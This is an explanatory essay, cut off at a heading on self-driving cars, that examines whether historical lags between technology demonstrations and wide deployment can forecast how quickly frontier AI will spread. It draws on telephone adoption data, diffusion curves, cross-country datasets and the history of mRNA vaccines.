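# Delays between demonstrated and widely deployed technology as a guide to AI

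## The argument from past delays

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a vehicle that could drive itself along a freeway outside Munich. Almost forty years later Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, holds a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks calls that tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

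Delays between a technology's first demonstration and its wide use are common, and forecasters use them to estimate how soon advanced AI will change the world. They usually focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some argue that because electricity and the personal computer took decades to matter after they first worked, AI probably will too, however capable the models become. Others think the comparison fails because AI is software that can help to spread itself. Estimates range from a few years to roughly a human lifetime.

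### What counts as a delay

Much of the disagreement arises because people measure the delay between different events. A *demonstration* is the first public showing that a technology can do the task, in a laboratory, a trial or a contest. The *first usable product* comes later and is the first version that people outside the developer can obtain and use for a practical purpose. A *release* makes a product available to users. Some authors call that "deployment", which is easily confused with *wide deployment*, a far more demanding standard. Wide deployment means regular use by a large share of the people or firms that could benefit. Since "large" is a matter of choice, anyone who claims wide deployment should state the share. The *deployment lag* is the time from demonstration to wide deployment, with both dates given. For self-driving cars, the lag began in 1987 and has not yet ended.

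*Diffusion*, the process by which use spreads among people and firms and deepens within them, takes place between the two dates. The term comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* treats it, in the summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, as the communication of an innovation over time among the members of a social system. *Depth of use* is how much of a user's work or activity the technology handles. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11% the year before. Counting users would therefore show that most doctors had adopted AI, but would miss how little its use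 in diagnosis had changed.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to base a forecast on. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the record of those cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. For example, a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do half of all office work takes the outside view by first asking how long the personal computer took to reach most desks.

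### The argument, step by step

With those terms the argument is short:

1. Most important technologies took decades to get from demonstration to wide impact.
2. AI is like those technologies in the relevant respects.
3. So the wide impact of AI will trail its capabilities by decades.

The historical premise has broad support, including from people who expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that new technologies have usually taken longer to spread than even sophisticated observers expected, and that electricity arguably needed up to forty years, though he thinks AI will take less time than that.

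The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI resembles electricity in whatever way made electricity slow to spread. The two differ in many ways, but few of those differences affect the forecast. If factories electrified slowly because owners had to rebuild them, the forecast depends on whether AI's users have anything comparable to rebuild. A critic can accept every date in the historical record and still reject the forecast by arguing that they don't.

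The conclusion is also stronger than the premises strictly support. Technologies in the reference class spread at different speeds, so a forecaster could accept both premises and still expect AI to be among the faster ones. The argument does not require AI research to stall, because a model could improve every month while its effect on the economy grew slowly.

### Who makes it

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, made this argument in a 2021 forum post, "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines". ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability or effect.) Barnett thought existing forecasts left out deployment lag, regulation of the kind that held back nuclear power, and a habit of overrating how general a success is. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, many researchers expected that a machine able to play chess well would soon do much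 else. Barnett thought these three factors would add a few decades even to a forecast built on optimistic assumptions, and found it hard to see AI transforming the economy within fifty years.

Only the point about lag, which regulation partly causes, belongs to the argument from past delays, because the point about chess concerns how capable the machines really are. Readers who accepted the lag and the regulation still disagreed widely about how long the delay would be. One moved a forecast out by about five years, and another, who complained that the reasoning "proves too much", also thought five years a fairer adjustment. Barnett later disowned parts of the chess argument but still thought people underrate regulation. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later debate in which Barnett gave the shorter estimate, a median of roughly 10 to 15 years until American economic growth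 passes 5% a year. Barnett's colleague Ege Erdil said 30 to 35 years or more.

Brooks, a roboticist, has not shifted at all. The essay on time scales separates four clocks that people tend to confuse:

- *Research.* A new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks counts about sixty years from the settled model of an artificial neuron in 1960 to today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots.
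- *Hype.* A technology can go from obscurity to the sides of San Francisco buses in a matter of months.
- *Deployment at scale.* Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes software 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
- *Reshaping the economy.* This takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale, as with domestic electrification or container shipping.

The research period ends at about the point where the deployment lag begins, so only the last two figures bear on the argument. They are also the ones with little support. For the 20-year figure, Brooks offers the example of Linux, an operating system that began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student knew of it within five years, but it won over Microsoft only in 2012. Microsoft's acceptance is an odd endpoint because the company had a competing product, and a different endpoint would probably give a shorter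 lag. When a reader asked whether such cycles might now be shrinking to ten years or so, Brooks replied that this was the familiar mistake of believing "this time is different". That is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it is not evidence about AI. A forecaster who always assumed that this time is not different could never learn that a reference class had stopped fitting.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published that April. They expect transformative economic and social effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades". They don't mean "normal" to belittle AI, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Unlike Barnett and Brooks, they propose a mechanism for the delay. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own causes of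 delay. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lay out the stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding onto the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users do better with it | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
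| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In legal work, the stages can be far apart. A language model that passes the bar exam is progress in methods. But lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions, so a law firm still needs a product it can trust with a brief. Its lawyers then have to learn what to hand over and what to check, and the firm may have to change how it bills and supervises. Courts may also have to change their rules. These steps take time, and better exam scores directly speed up few of them.

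The stages also feed back into one another. Developers learn from use what to fix, so slow adoption also slows further invention. Narayanan's example is again the self-driving car, which improved over decades of driving on real roads. If this holds for AI in general, capability will not get far ahead of adoption, because some of it has to come from use. This claim is stronger than the three-step argument alone, and more doubtful. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, notes that people who expect fast progress would exempt skills such as writing code, which developers can train and test in the laboratory.

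Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that releasing an AI model does not mean it has been widely adopted, and that more capable models will not by themselves remove barriers to adoption that lie outside the models.

### The case for a short lag

Those who expect AI to spread fast can accept that past technologies spread slowly and still argue that the reasons don't apply to AI. Firms that wanted electric motors had to buy them, but most firms that want a language model already own the computers and internet connection they need to use one. The model behind a subscription can also improve during the contract, whereas a motor did not improve after purchase. Finally, AI might help with its own installation, which a motor could not do.

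Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *My AI Opinions* that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. Computers were hard to adopt because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. An AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs could do that work too. It could start connecting itself to a customer's systems the day after the contract was signed, and draw up the staff training plan. This is close to true by definition, since installing software is knowledge work. A reply to Barnett's post similarly argued that such a system would be more like a highly educated immigrant than a new machine, and that skilled immigrants find jobs in weeks without anyone redesigning the economy around them. *Lab vs. Life* adds that even if most firms hesitate, a few nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries may go ahead, and the cautious would then have to follow or lose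 business.

Alexander takes the idea of self-installing AI seriously but still gives an even chance that the "diffusion gap" will last a decade or more. Alexander defines this gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does at least half of them, and gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years. Regulation accounts for nearly all of the chance that it exceeds ten. The forecast starts from the personal computer, which by Alexander's reckoning took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and adjusts from there. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the rhetoric on either side would suggest. However, the two forecasts start from different points, since Alexander's gap begins only when AI can already do almost all office work. Before then, the argument about self-installation is much weaker,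 because a model that cannot yet do the job of an IT department cannot replace one.

Even people who sell AI currently report friction in its adoption. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that there is "a huge overhang" between what models could do and how firms use them, partly because people at large enterprises do not know the technology. For now, this supports the case for slow deployment. It also means that unused ability is accumulating, and much of it could reach the economy at once if something removed the friction.

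Another objection is that AI is too unlike earlier technologies for the comparison to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that every earlier general-purpose technology (one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions) complemented human thought, while AI imitates it, so electricity may be the wrong reference class. Yet the essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It also says that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. The concession makes sense, because the length of the delay may depend mostly on institutions, and a hospital has the same committees, insurers and liability lawyers whatever technology it is adopting.

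### Why the length matters for AI safety

Suppose that AI takes over most office work twenty years after it becomes able to do it. Regulators could write rules based on what went wrong for the first users, courts could settle who pays for damage, and firms could find out which checks are worth their cost. If the lag is two years, most of those rules have to be written before there is much evidence to base them on. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from a long lag in their guide. They argue that because risks materialise when people deploy AI and not when developers build it, society has many points at which to act and can worry less about the pace of research. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb and respond to shocks, over drastic measures against a superintelligence that they do not expect. Someone who expects a short lag will think this relies on time that society may not have. Even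 a long lag offers little protection against harms that a handful of users could cause, or that could occur inside a developer's own laboratory.

A long lag is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, institutions are slow to respond for much the same reasons that they are slow to adopt. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. A twenty-year lag helps only if institutions use it to prepare. Second, the lag is partly a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction, and some of the delay they foresee comes from safety rules, liability and human supervision that they want societies to keep. If governments relaxed those rules because they expected AI to spread slowly anyway, it would spread faster.

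The average past delay cannot settle how long AI will take to be widely deployed, because it mixes delays with different causes, and AI may share only some of them. Some technologies, such as mRNA vaccines and self-driving cars, were delayed while developers made them reliable and regulators approved them. Electric vehicles needed new factories, and drivers had old cars to wear out first. The internet needed a physical network and enough other users, and electric motors did little for factories until owners reorganised the work around them. Chess and Go programs faced almost none of these obstacles and spread very quickly among players once they were good enough.

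## How the delay is measured

Published figures for how long the same technology took to spread can differ by decades. To measure the delay, an author must choose which event marks the start, what level of use marks the end, and whose use counts.

### Start, end and population: the telephone

Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876. The United States had three telephones that year, 167,000 in 1886 and nearly 18 million by 1926, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Daily Feature for December 7*. The country had roughly 12 million households in 1886, so even if every telephone was in a home, fewer than 2% of households could have had one. The bureau's yearly figures for the share of households with a telephone, in *Selected Communications Media* (2003), start at about 35% in 1920 and pass 70% in the mid-1950s.

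| Share of US households with a telephone | When | Years after 1876 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Probably between 1900 and 1910 | About 25 to 35 |
| 30% | Before 1920 | Roughly 40 |
| 70% | Mid-1950s | Almost 80 |

The date for 10% is an estimate, because the household figures start too late to show it. Even so, the telephone's delay could be 30, 40 or 80 years for the same country and start date, depending on which level of adoption is used as the endpoint.

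The measured delay also depends on which population is counted. In 1920, 38.7% of American farms had telephones, slightly more than the average for all households. The farm share fell to 25.0% by 1940 and reached 65.0% only in 1959, according to the USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*. Farms therefore passed 30% twice, once before 1920 and once in the early 1940s, and a forecaster could defend either date. The share also varied by state. In 1960, about one in five American households had no telephone, but in Mississippi the share was 55%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*.

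Telephone ownership is also a poor measure of how much people used the telephone. In 1926 a three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $11.30, or about $152 at mid-2010s prices. Most homes with a telephone presumably made very few such calls.

The start date is as hard to choose as the end date. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that the telephone took about six decades to go from 0% to 70% of American households. Counting from the telephone's demonstration in 1876 would add almost twenty years, probably because the chart behind the estimate shows the telephone only once a visible share of homes had one. A forecaster could also start from the first usable product instead of the demonstration. The research group AI Impacts found that the first version of a major technology usually has little or no practical value. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable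 took a whole day to send a couple of sentences and failed completely after three weeks.

Electric cars show how arbitrary the choice of start date can be. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) count from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype city car. They get an average lag of 37 years, which puts the arrival of electric cars in the average country at about 2010. Counting from around 1900, when electric cars were already on sale, would give a lag of more than a century, while counting from the first lithium-ion models of the late 2000s would give a year or two. The same problem arises for AI, where counting from the language model GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT adds two years to every lag. For durable goods, the end date is also ambiguous, since a technology can dominate new sales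 years before it makes up most of the stock in use.

### The logistic curve

Plotted against time, the share of people using a technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves of this kind to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957, and later researchers did the same for other inventions. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

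s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

- *s(t)* is the share of the population that uses the technology in year *t*.
- *L* is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. It can be well below 100%.
- *t₀* is the midpoint, the year in which the share reaches half of *L*.
- *k* is the growth rate per year. A larger *k* makes the curve steeper.
- *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is very large, so the share is close to zero. At the midpoint the term equals 1, so the share is *L*/2. After that, the term shrinks towards zero and the share approaches *L*.

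A convenient measure of speed is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The share is 10% of *L* when the denominator equals 10, which means that e^(−k(t − t₀)) = 9. Taking logarithms gives t = t₀ − ln(9)/k. The share is 90% of *L* when the denominator equals 10/9, so the exponential term is 1/9 and t = t₀ + ln(9)/k. Subtracting the first date from the second gives

2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k.

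With k = 0.44 a year, the rise takes ten years, and the number of users is at first multiplied by e^0.44 each year, an increase of about 55%. With k = 0.11, the rise takes forty years and early growth is about 12% a year.

The formula leaves out the years between the demonstration and the 10% mark, which for the telephone were probably about three decades. It also measures adoption as a share of its eventual ceiling, which may be low. If only half of all firms could ever use a technology, "90%" would mean 45% of all firms.

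Researchers disagree about why the curve has this shape. Fink and colleagues describe two main kinds of explanation. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology after learning about it from those who already have it. In rank models, potential users differ in size, skills or need, and each adopts when it becomes worthwhile for them. The difference matters to a forecaster because publicity speeds up adoption in an epidemic model but does little to sway a firm that has known about the technology for years and is waiting for the price to fall.

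### Where real curves depart from it

The formula fits telephone adoption badly. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 35% in 1920 and 70% in the mid-1950s needs a *k* of about 0.043, so the climb from 10% to 90% would take a century. The same curve implies that 11% of households had a telephone in 1886, but the true figure was below 2%. Telephones spread much faster before 1920, and much more slowly afterwards, than any single logistic curve allows. The share of farms with a telephone even fell, which the formula cannot represent.

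A large Oxford study found a milder departure than the telephone's across technologies in general. For the doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) narrowed 1,362 historical series to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Once rescaled for size, date and speed, the 120 curves have much the same shape, and a single formula explains 93% of the variation. The shape is asymmetric, with a slower second half. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a working paper by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), presents the same research.

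The two curves slow down differently. On the logistic curve, the growth rate is k(1 − s/L), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. On the better-fitting Bertalanffy–Richards curve, it is k(1 − (s/L)^β), with β about 2/3. Halfway to the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to 50% of its initial value on the logistic curve and to 37% on the other. A technology with an initial growth rate of k = 0.44 would take about 13 years to go from 10% to 90% on the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, compared with ten on the logistic curve. Forecasters who see fast early growth and assume a symmetric logistic curve will therefore expect the last users too soon.

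Wagenvoort and colleagues do not try to derive the asymmetry from first principles. The last users may be harder to win than the first, as in Mississippi. The asymmetry is also too weak to explain the telephone's poor fit, since an asymmetric Bertalanffy–Richards curve through the same two points still puts the 1886 share at almost 10%. Most of that misfit comes from the telephone's own history, including its long decline on farms.

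A more serious difficulty for forecasters is that the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Well below the midpoint, curves with very different values of *L* look nearly identical, because all of them are close to exponential growth. Wagenvoort shows that standard fitting methods underestimate the ceiling, and can do so even after 30% of the curve is complete. The thesis's own method does better, and its forecasts from 5% of the eventual ceiling are typically within a factor of two. But a forecaster at that stage doesn't know that the technology is at 5%. The same method puts solar power somewhere between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level today.

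### Arrival in a country

The largest datasets on lags compare countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Adoption here means a technology's first use in a country, so the 45 years do not include the time it then took to become common.

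For most countries, nobody recorded when a technology was first used. Comin and Hobijn had yearly figures for how much of a technology was in use, such as steamship tonnage or the number of telephones, and inferred the starting date from the shape of the curve. Their model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions, each of which costs a fixed sum to introduce. While a country has only a few versions in use, each new one adds a lot, so use grows steeply. Later versions add less, and growth settles to a steady trend.

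In the estimated equation, this effect appears as a multiple of ln(t − T), where *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), so the effect adds five times as much to annual growth ten years after adoption as it does after fifty. A country where use is still climbing steeply and levelling off fast must therefore have started later than one where the curve has nearly straightened out. The height of the curve doesn't matter, so a poor country with few telephones and a rich one with many can have the same adoption lag.

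A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn illustrates the method with steam and motor ships. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The American lag is 25 years, counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

The method requires good data and some strong assumptions. Comin and Hobijn estimated the long-run trend and the strength of the bend from American figures, then assumed that both were the same in every other country. Of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, they discarded 394 because the estimated adoption came more than ten years before the invention, and another 51 because the estimates were too imprecise. The averages use the remaining two-thirds. The draft's average is 47 years, two more than the published figure. Its median is 35 years, lower than the average because a few old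 technologies in late-adopting countries raise the average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

In the same draft, technologies that were a decade newer had lags 4.3 years shorter. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so digital technology cannot be its only cause.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. They also measured how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived, after allowing for national income. A later arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down.

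Over two centuries, adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gap in when technologies arrived narrowed, but the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. On average, countries outside the West used a technology at 47% of the Western level, and the shortfall was larger for newer inventions.

The WIPO paper, by Fink and colleagues, updates the data by adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, and they report a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed estimates, because the only two technologies in the dataset from after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

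Those two are also an odd basis for a general claim about speed. The 4G data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Treating 4G as a new invention also means measuring its lag from 2009, although cellphones date from 1973 and have an average lag of 14 years in the same dataset. Counting each generation of AI model as a separate technology could produce very short lags in the same way. Some of the newer hardware also spread slowly. Solar cells, which Fink and colleagues date from 1954, had an average lag of 56 years.

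All three datasets estimate when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri estimate, for example, that the telephone arrived an average of 49 years after its invention. The United States had telephones from the first year but took almost 80 years to connect 70% of its households.

The arrival lag for frontier AI is already close to zero. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later, as other countries caught up. Neither the 45-year average arrival lag nor the fall in arrival lags is therefore good evidence of how long American firms will take to put AI to use.

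### American households

Data on American households are closer to what most AI forecasters want, because they track adoption in one leading country until most households have the technology. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the number of years that household technologies, from electricity to the microwave oven, took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of homes. The time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000.

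Extending the trend to 2022 gives a prediction for a product launched in that year:

| Share of US households | Predicted years after launch | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 2030 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 2032 or 2033 |
| 50% | 12 | 2034 |
| 70% | 13 | 2035 |

More than half of the predicted delay passes before 10% of American households have the technology. In the prediction, adoption then rises from 10% to 70% in only five years, because newer technologies have historically spread faster only in the later stages. Epoch found no decline in the time to reach 10%, and in the sample behind the prediction that time rose slightly.

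The sample is small and consists mostly of consumer electronics. One refrigerator serves a whole household, but each employee has to learn to use a chatbot, and a company that wants to automate its accounts has to do more than install a product. The trend is therefore a reasonable benchmark for consumer products but a much weaker guide to depth of use at work.

### Technologies that never spread

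Nearly all of these figures describe successes. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from many countries, and Wagenvoort kept only those that had passed 80% of their estimated ceiling. Such samples have survivorship bias because they leave out the technologies that never spread, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Many technologies have been demonstrated but never widely deployed. Inventors have built flying cars since the early twentieth century, and almost nobody owns one. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it regularly and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, at the New York World's Fair in 1964, began selling the service in 1970 and gave up within the decade because it had too few customers.

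Forecasters need to estimate both the chance that a technology spreads at all and how long it takes if it does. The average delay among technologies that spread gives only the second. Leaving out the first matters little for chatbots, which already have a mass audience, but it matters more for particular uses, such as AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor, which could work in trials and still never become normal practice.

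The Picturephone also shows that an apparent failure can turn out to be a delay. In 1980 it looked like a dead end. By 2020 video calls were routine, though on different equipment, and a historian could count the same episode as a delay of half a century.

A related bias makes recent technologies look faster than they are. A technology invented in 2000 can appear in a sample of mature technologies only if it matured within about 25 years, while one invented in 1880 could have taken more than a century. Wagenvoort finds that growth rates have risen roughly exponentially, but warns that the sample may exclude recent technologies that spread slowly. Epoch included only technologies that had reached 70% of households by 2005, when its data end. This excluded even the internet, though Epoch says the selection does not change its conclusions much. The country datasets have a similar limit, since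 a country that has not yet adopted a technology has no adoption curve to measure. In data that end in 2023, the longest measurable lag for 4G is 14 years.

Even so, the speed-up is probably real. Comin and Hobijn found it among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to reach late adopters before the data ended. Its size in recent decades is much less certain, which makes a forecast that extends the trend to AI uncertain too.

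## Making a demonstration reliable and getting it approved: mRNA vaccines and self-driving cars

The lag between demonstration and wide deployment of mRNA vaccines was thirty years or one, depending on which experiment counts as the demonstration. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for a harmless piece of a virus. The recipient's cells build that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

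### Thirty years of obstacles

Biologists discovered mRNA in 1961. In 1990, Jon Wolff and colleagues injected it into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the proteins it encoded. Kim notes in *RNA therapy* (2022) that they used no delivery system. The experiment showed that injected mRNA could produce proteins in a living animal, but it did not show that those proteins would provoke a useful immune response.

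A second group supplied that evidence in 1993. They made mRNA for an influenza protein, enclosed it in small fatty bubbles and injected it into mice, which produced immune cells that attack flu-infected cells. Researchers now had the basic idea of an mRNA vaccine and some evidence that it worked in animals, but little funding followed. *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to worries that mRNA was unstable, was hard to get into cells and could set off unwanted immune reactions.

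The mRNA was unstable because enzymes in the body break down loose RNA from its ends. Natural mRNA has a chemical cap at one end and a long tail at the other, which slow the enzymes. Chemists learned to add both to synthetic mRNA and adjust their structure, so each molecule lasted longer and yielded more protein.

The immune reactions were a harder problem. Cells have sensors that detect foreign RNA, a sign of viral infection, and respond by shutting down protein production, so an mRNA drug tended to suppress production of the protein it encoded. In 2005 Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and colleagues found that RNA largely escaped the sensors if some of its nucleosides (building blocks) had small chemical changes that also occur in nature. Replacing uridine with a variant called pseudouridine mattered most later. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2023.

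The remaining problem was getting the mRNA into cells. An mRNA molecule is large and negatively charged, and does not easily cross a cell's membrane. The solution was the lipid nanoparticle, a tiny ball of fats. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain how these particles work in *Progress and prospects of mRNA-based drugs in pre-clinical and clinical applications*. About half of the molecules in each particle are "ionisable" lipids, whose charge depends on acidity. In acid they are positively charged, so they bind to the mRNA during manufacture. In the blood they are neutral, which makes them less toxic. When a cell takes the particle into a small acidic compartment, the lipids become charged again and help the mRNA escape into the rest of the cell. Researchers had not originally developed these particles for mRNA. The first approved drug to use them, in 2018, carried a different kind of RNA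 that silences a gene.

Human trials began before all this was in place. In 2004 a German team injected mRNA into patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, using a protein called protamine to protect it. The results, published in 2008, showed more immune cells directed at the tumour but did not establish that patients lived longer. In 2013 the company CureVac began the first trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, rabies, again with protamine. Healthy volunteers produced working antibodies if they received the vaccine from a needle-free injector, but not from an ordinary syringe, so the vaccine was not a practical product.

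CureVac's COVID vaccine gives some idea of how much the 2005 discovery contributed. It used lipid nanoparticles but unmodified nucleosides, and was 48% effective in its main trial in 2021, compared with about 95% for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. CureVac also used a lower dose and ran its trial after new variants had spread, so the unmodified nucleosides may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that an mRNA vaccine missing one component could have been ready in 2020 but much less useful.

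### Why the last stage took less than a year

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March. The large trials of the two mRNA vaccines, Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's, started in late July and reported in November, and American regulators authorised both in December. During 2021 the manufacturers delivered more than 3 billion doses. By the end of the year more than half of all Americans had received two doses of an mRNA vaccine, which is wide deployment by most standards.

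The speed came partly from the earlier research. Kim explains that once the chemistry and delivery method exist, developers can aim an RNA drug at a new target by changing the RNA sequence. Researchers had also learned from two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, which viral protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape.

The rest of the time saved came from the emergency, mostly because companies waited less between steps. A company normally finishes a small safety trial, studies the results, raises money and only then plans a larger trial. In 2020 the companies prepared each phase while the previous one was still running, and Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases into one combined trial. The trials were still large for vaccine trials, with about 44,000 people enrolled in Pfizer and BioNTech's and about 30,000 in Moderna's.

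Governments carried much of the financial risk. The United States committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and doses, and agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded. Germany gave BioNTech up to €375 million. Manufacturers could therefore build production lines and fill vials before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, although they would have thrown the stock away if the trials had failed. Regulators also reviewed data as it arrived and accepted about two months of safety follow-up for emergency authorisation, leaving full approval for later.

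The pandemic itself sped up the trials, because a vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer and BioNTech needed about 170 cases, and the virus was spreading so fast that they had them within four months. The same trial might have taken years for a rare disease.

Moderna's flu vaccine shows how much these conditions mattered, because the company used the same basic technology without an emergency. Its COVID vaccine went from first volunteer to American authorisation in nine months. Its flu vaccine took five years, from July 2021 to August 2026. Some of that time went on improving the vaccine, since an early version did poorly against one of the two main types of flu virus. But flu vaccines already existed, so Moderna also had to show that its product compared well with them. The main trial covered more than 40,000 adults aged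 50 and over and found the vaccine 26.6% more effective than a standard-dose flu shot, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first refused to review the application (Dent, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initially refusing to review it*, 2026). When it did approve the vaccine, it required a further study in people aged 65 and over.

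After approval, the annual purchasing cycle alone added a further delay of about a year. Moderna had missed the period when American buyers sign contracts for the 2026 flu season, so analysts expected little revenue before the second half of 2027.

### Other mRNA products in 2026

Six years after the COVID vaccines, few other mRNA products are on sale. The United States approved one against RSV, a common respiratory virus, in 2024. The European Union approved Moderna's combined flu and COVID vaccine in April 2026, and *World's first coronavirus and flu vaccine administered* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported the first injection, in Germany, that December. Moderna had withdrawn its American application for the vaccine in 2025, after the FDA asked for more evidence on the flu component.

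Treating cancer was one of the first uses of mRNA that researchers tried in people, and it is only now close to approval. KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* describes a trial of more than 1,100 patients, reported in October 2026. Each patient in the vaccine group received mRNA matched to the mutations in their own tumour, and Merck's immune therapy Keytruda. After two years, 82.2% of them were free of cancer, compared with 70% of those who had Keytruda alone. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised mRNA-based neoantigen therapy* gives the same 42% reduction in risk. The companies expect to launch the vaccine in 2027, which would be 23 years after the first melanoma patients received mRNA injections.

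### Thirty years or one

The start date of the delay for the COVID vaccines is unclear, but the end date is fairly clear, because more than half of Americans had two mRNA doses by the end of 2021.

| Event counted as the demonstration | Year | Years until 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse muscle makes a protein from injected mRNA | 1990 | 31 |
| Mice show an immune response to a flu protein | 1993 | 28 |
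| Melanoma patients receive mRNA by injection | 2004 | 17 |
| First human trial against an infectious disease | 2013 | 8 |
| Large trials show protection against COVID | 2020 | 1 |

Other start dates are possible. *Advancements in RNA-based therapies from bench to bedside* (Singh, Tekade and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vaccines to more than four decades of research because it includes earlier discoveries about RNA and its enzymes.

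If a demonstration means protecting people from disease, mRNA vaccines were first demonstrated in November 2020, and the deployment lag was about a year. Scientists spent most of the preceding thirty years making the technology work, which Brooks would count as research. A forecaster who applies the thirty-year figure to an AI system that already does its job counts the research period twice.

The one-year figure is just as easy to misuse. It depended on an emergency and on a product that required almost nothing of its users beyond turning up for two injections. It is also measured from an unusually strong demonstration, controlled trials in tens of thousands of ordinary people going about their lives. Few AI demonstrations come close. A model's success at diagnosing disease from a curated set of images is a real result, but it may be closer to the 1993 mouse experiments than to the 2020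 trials.

### Self-driving cars

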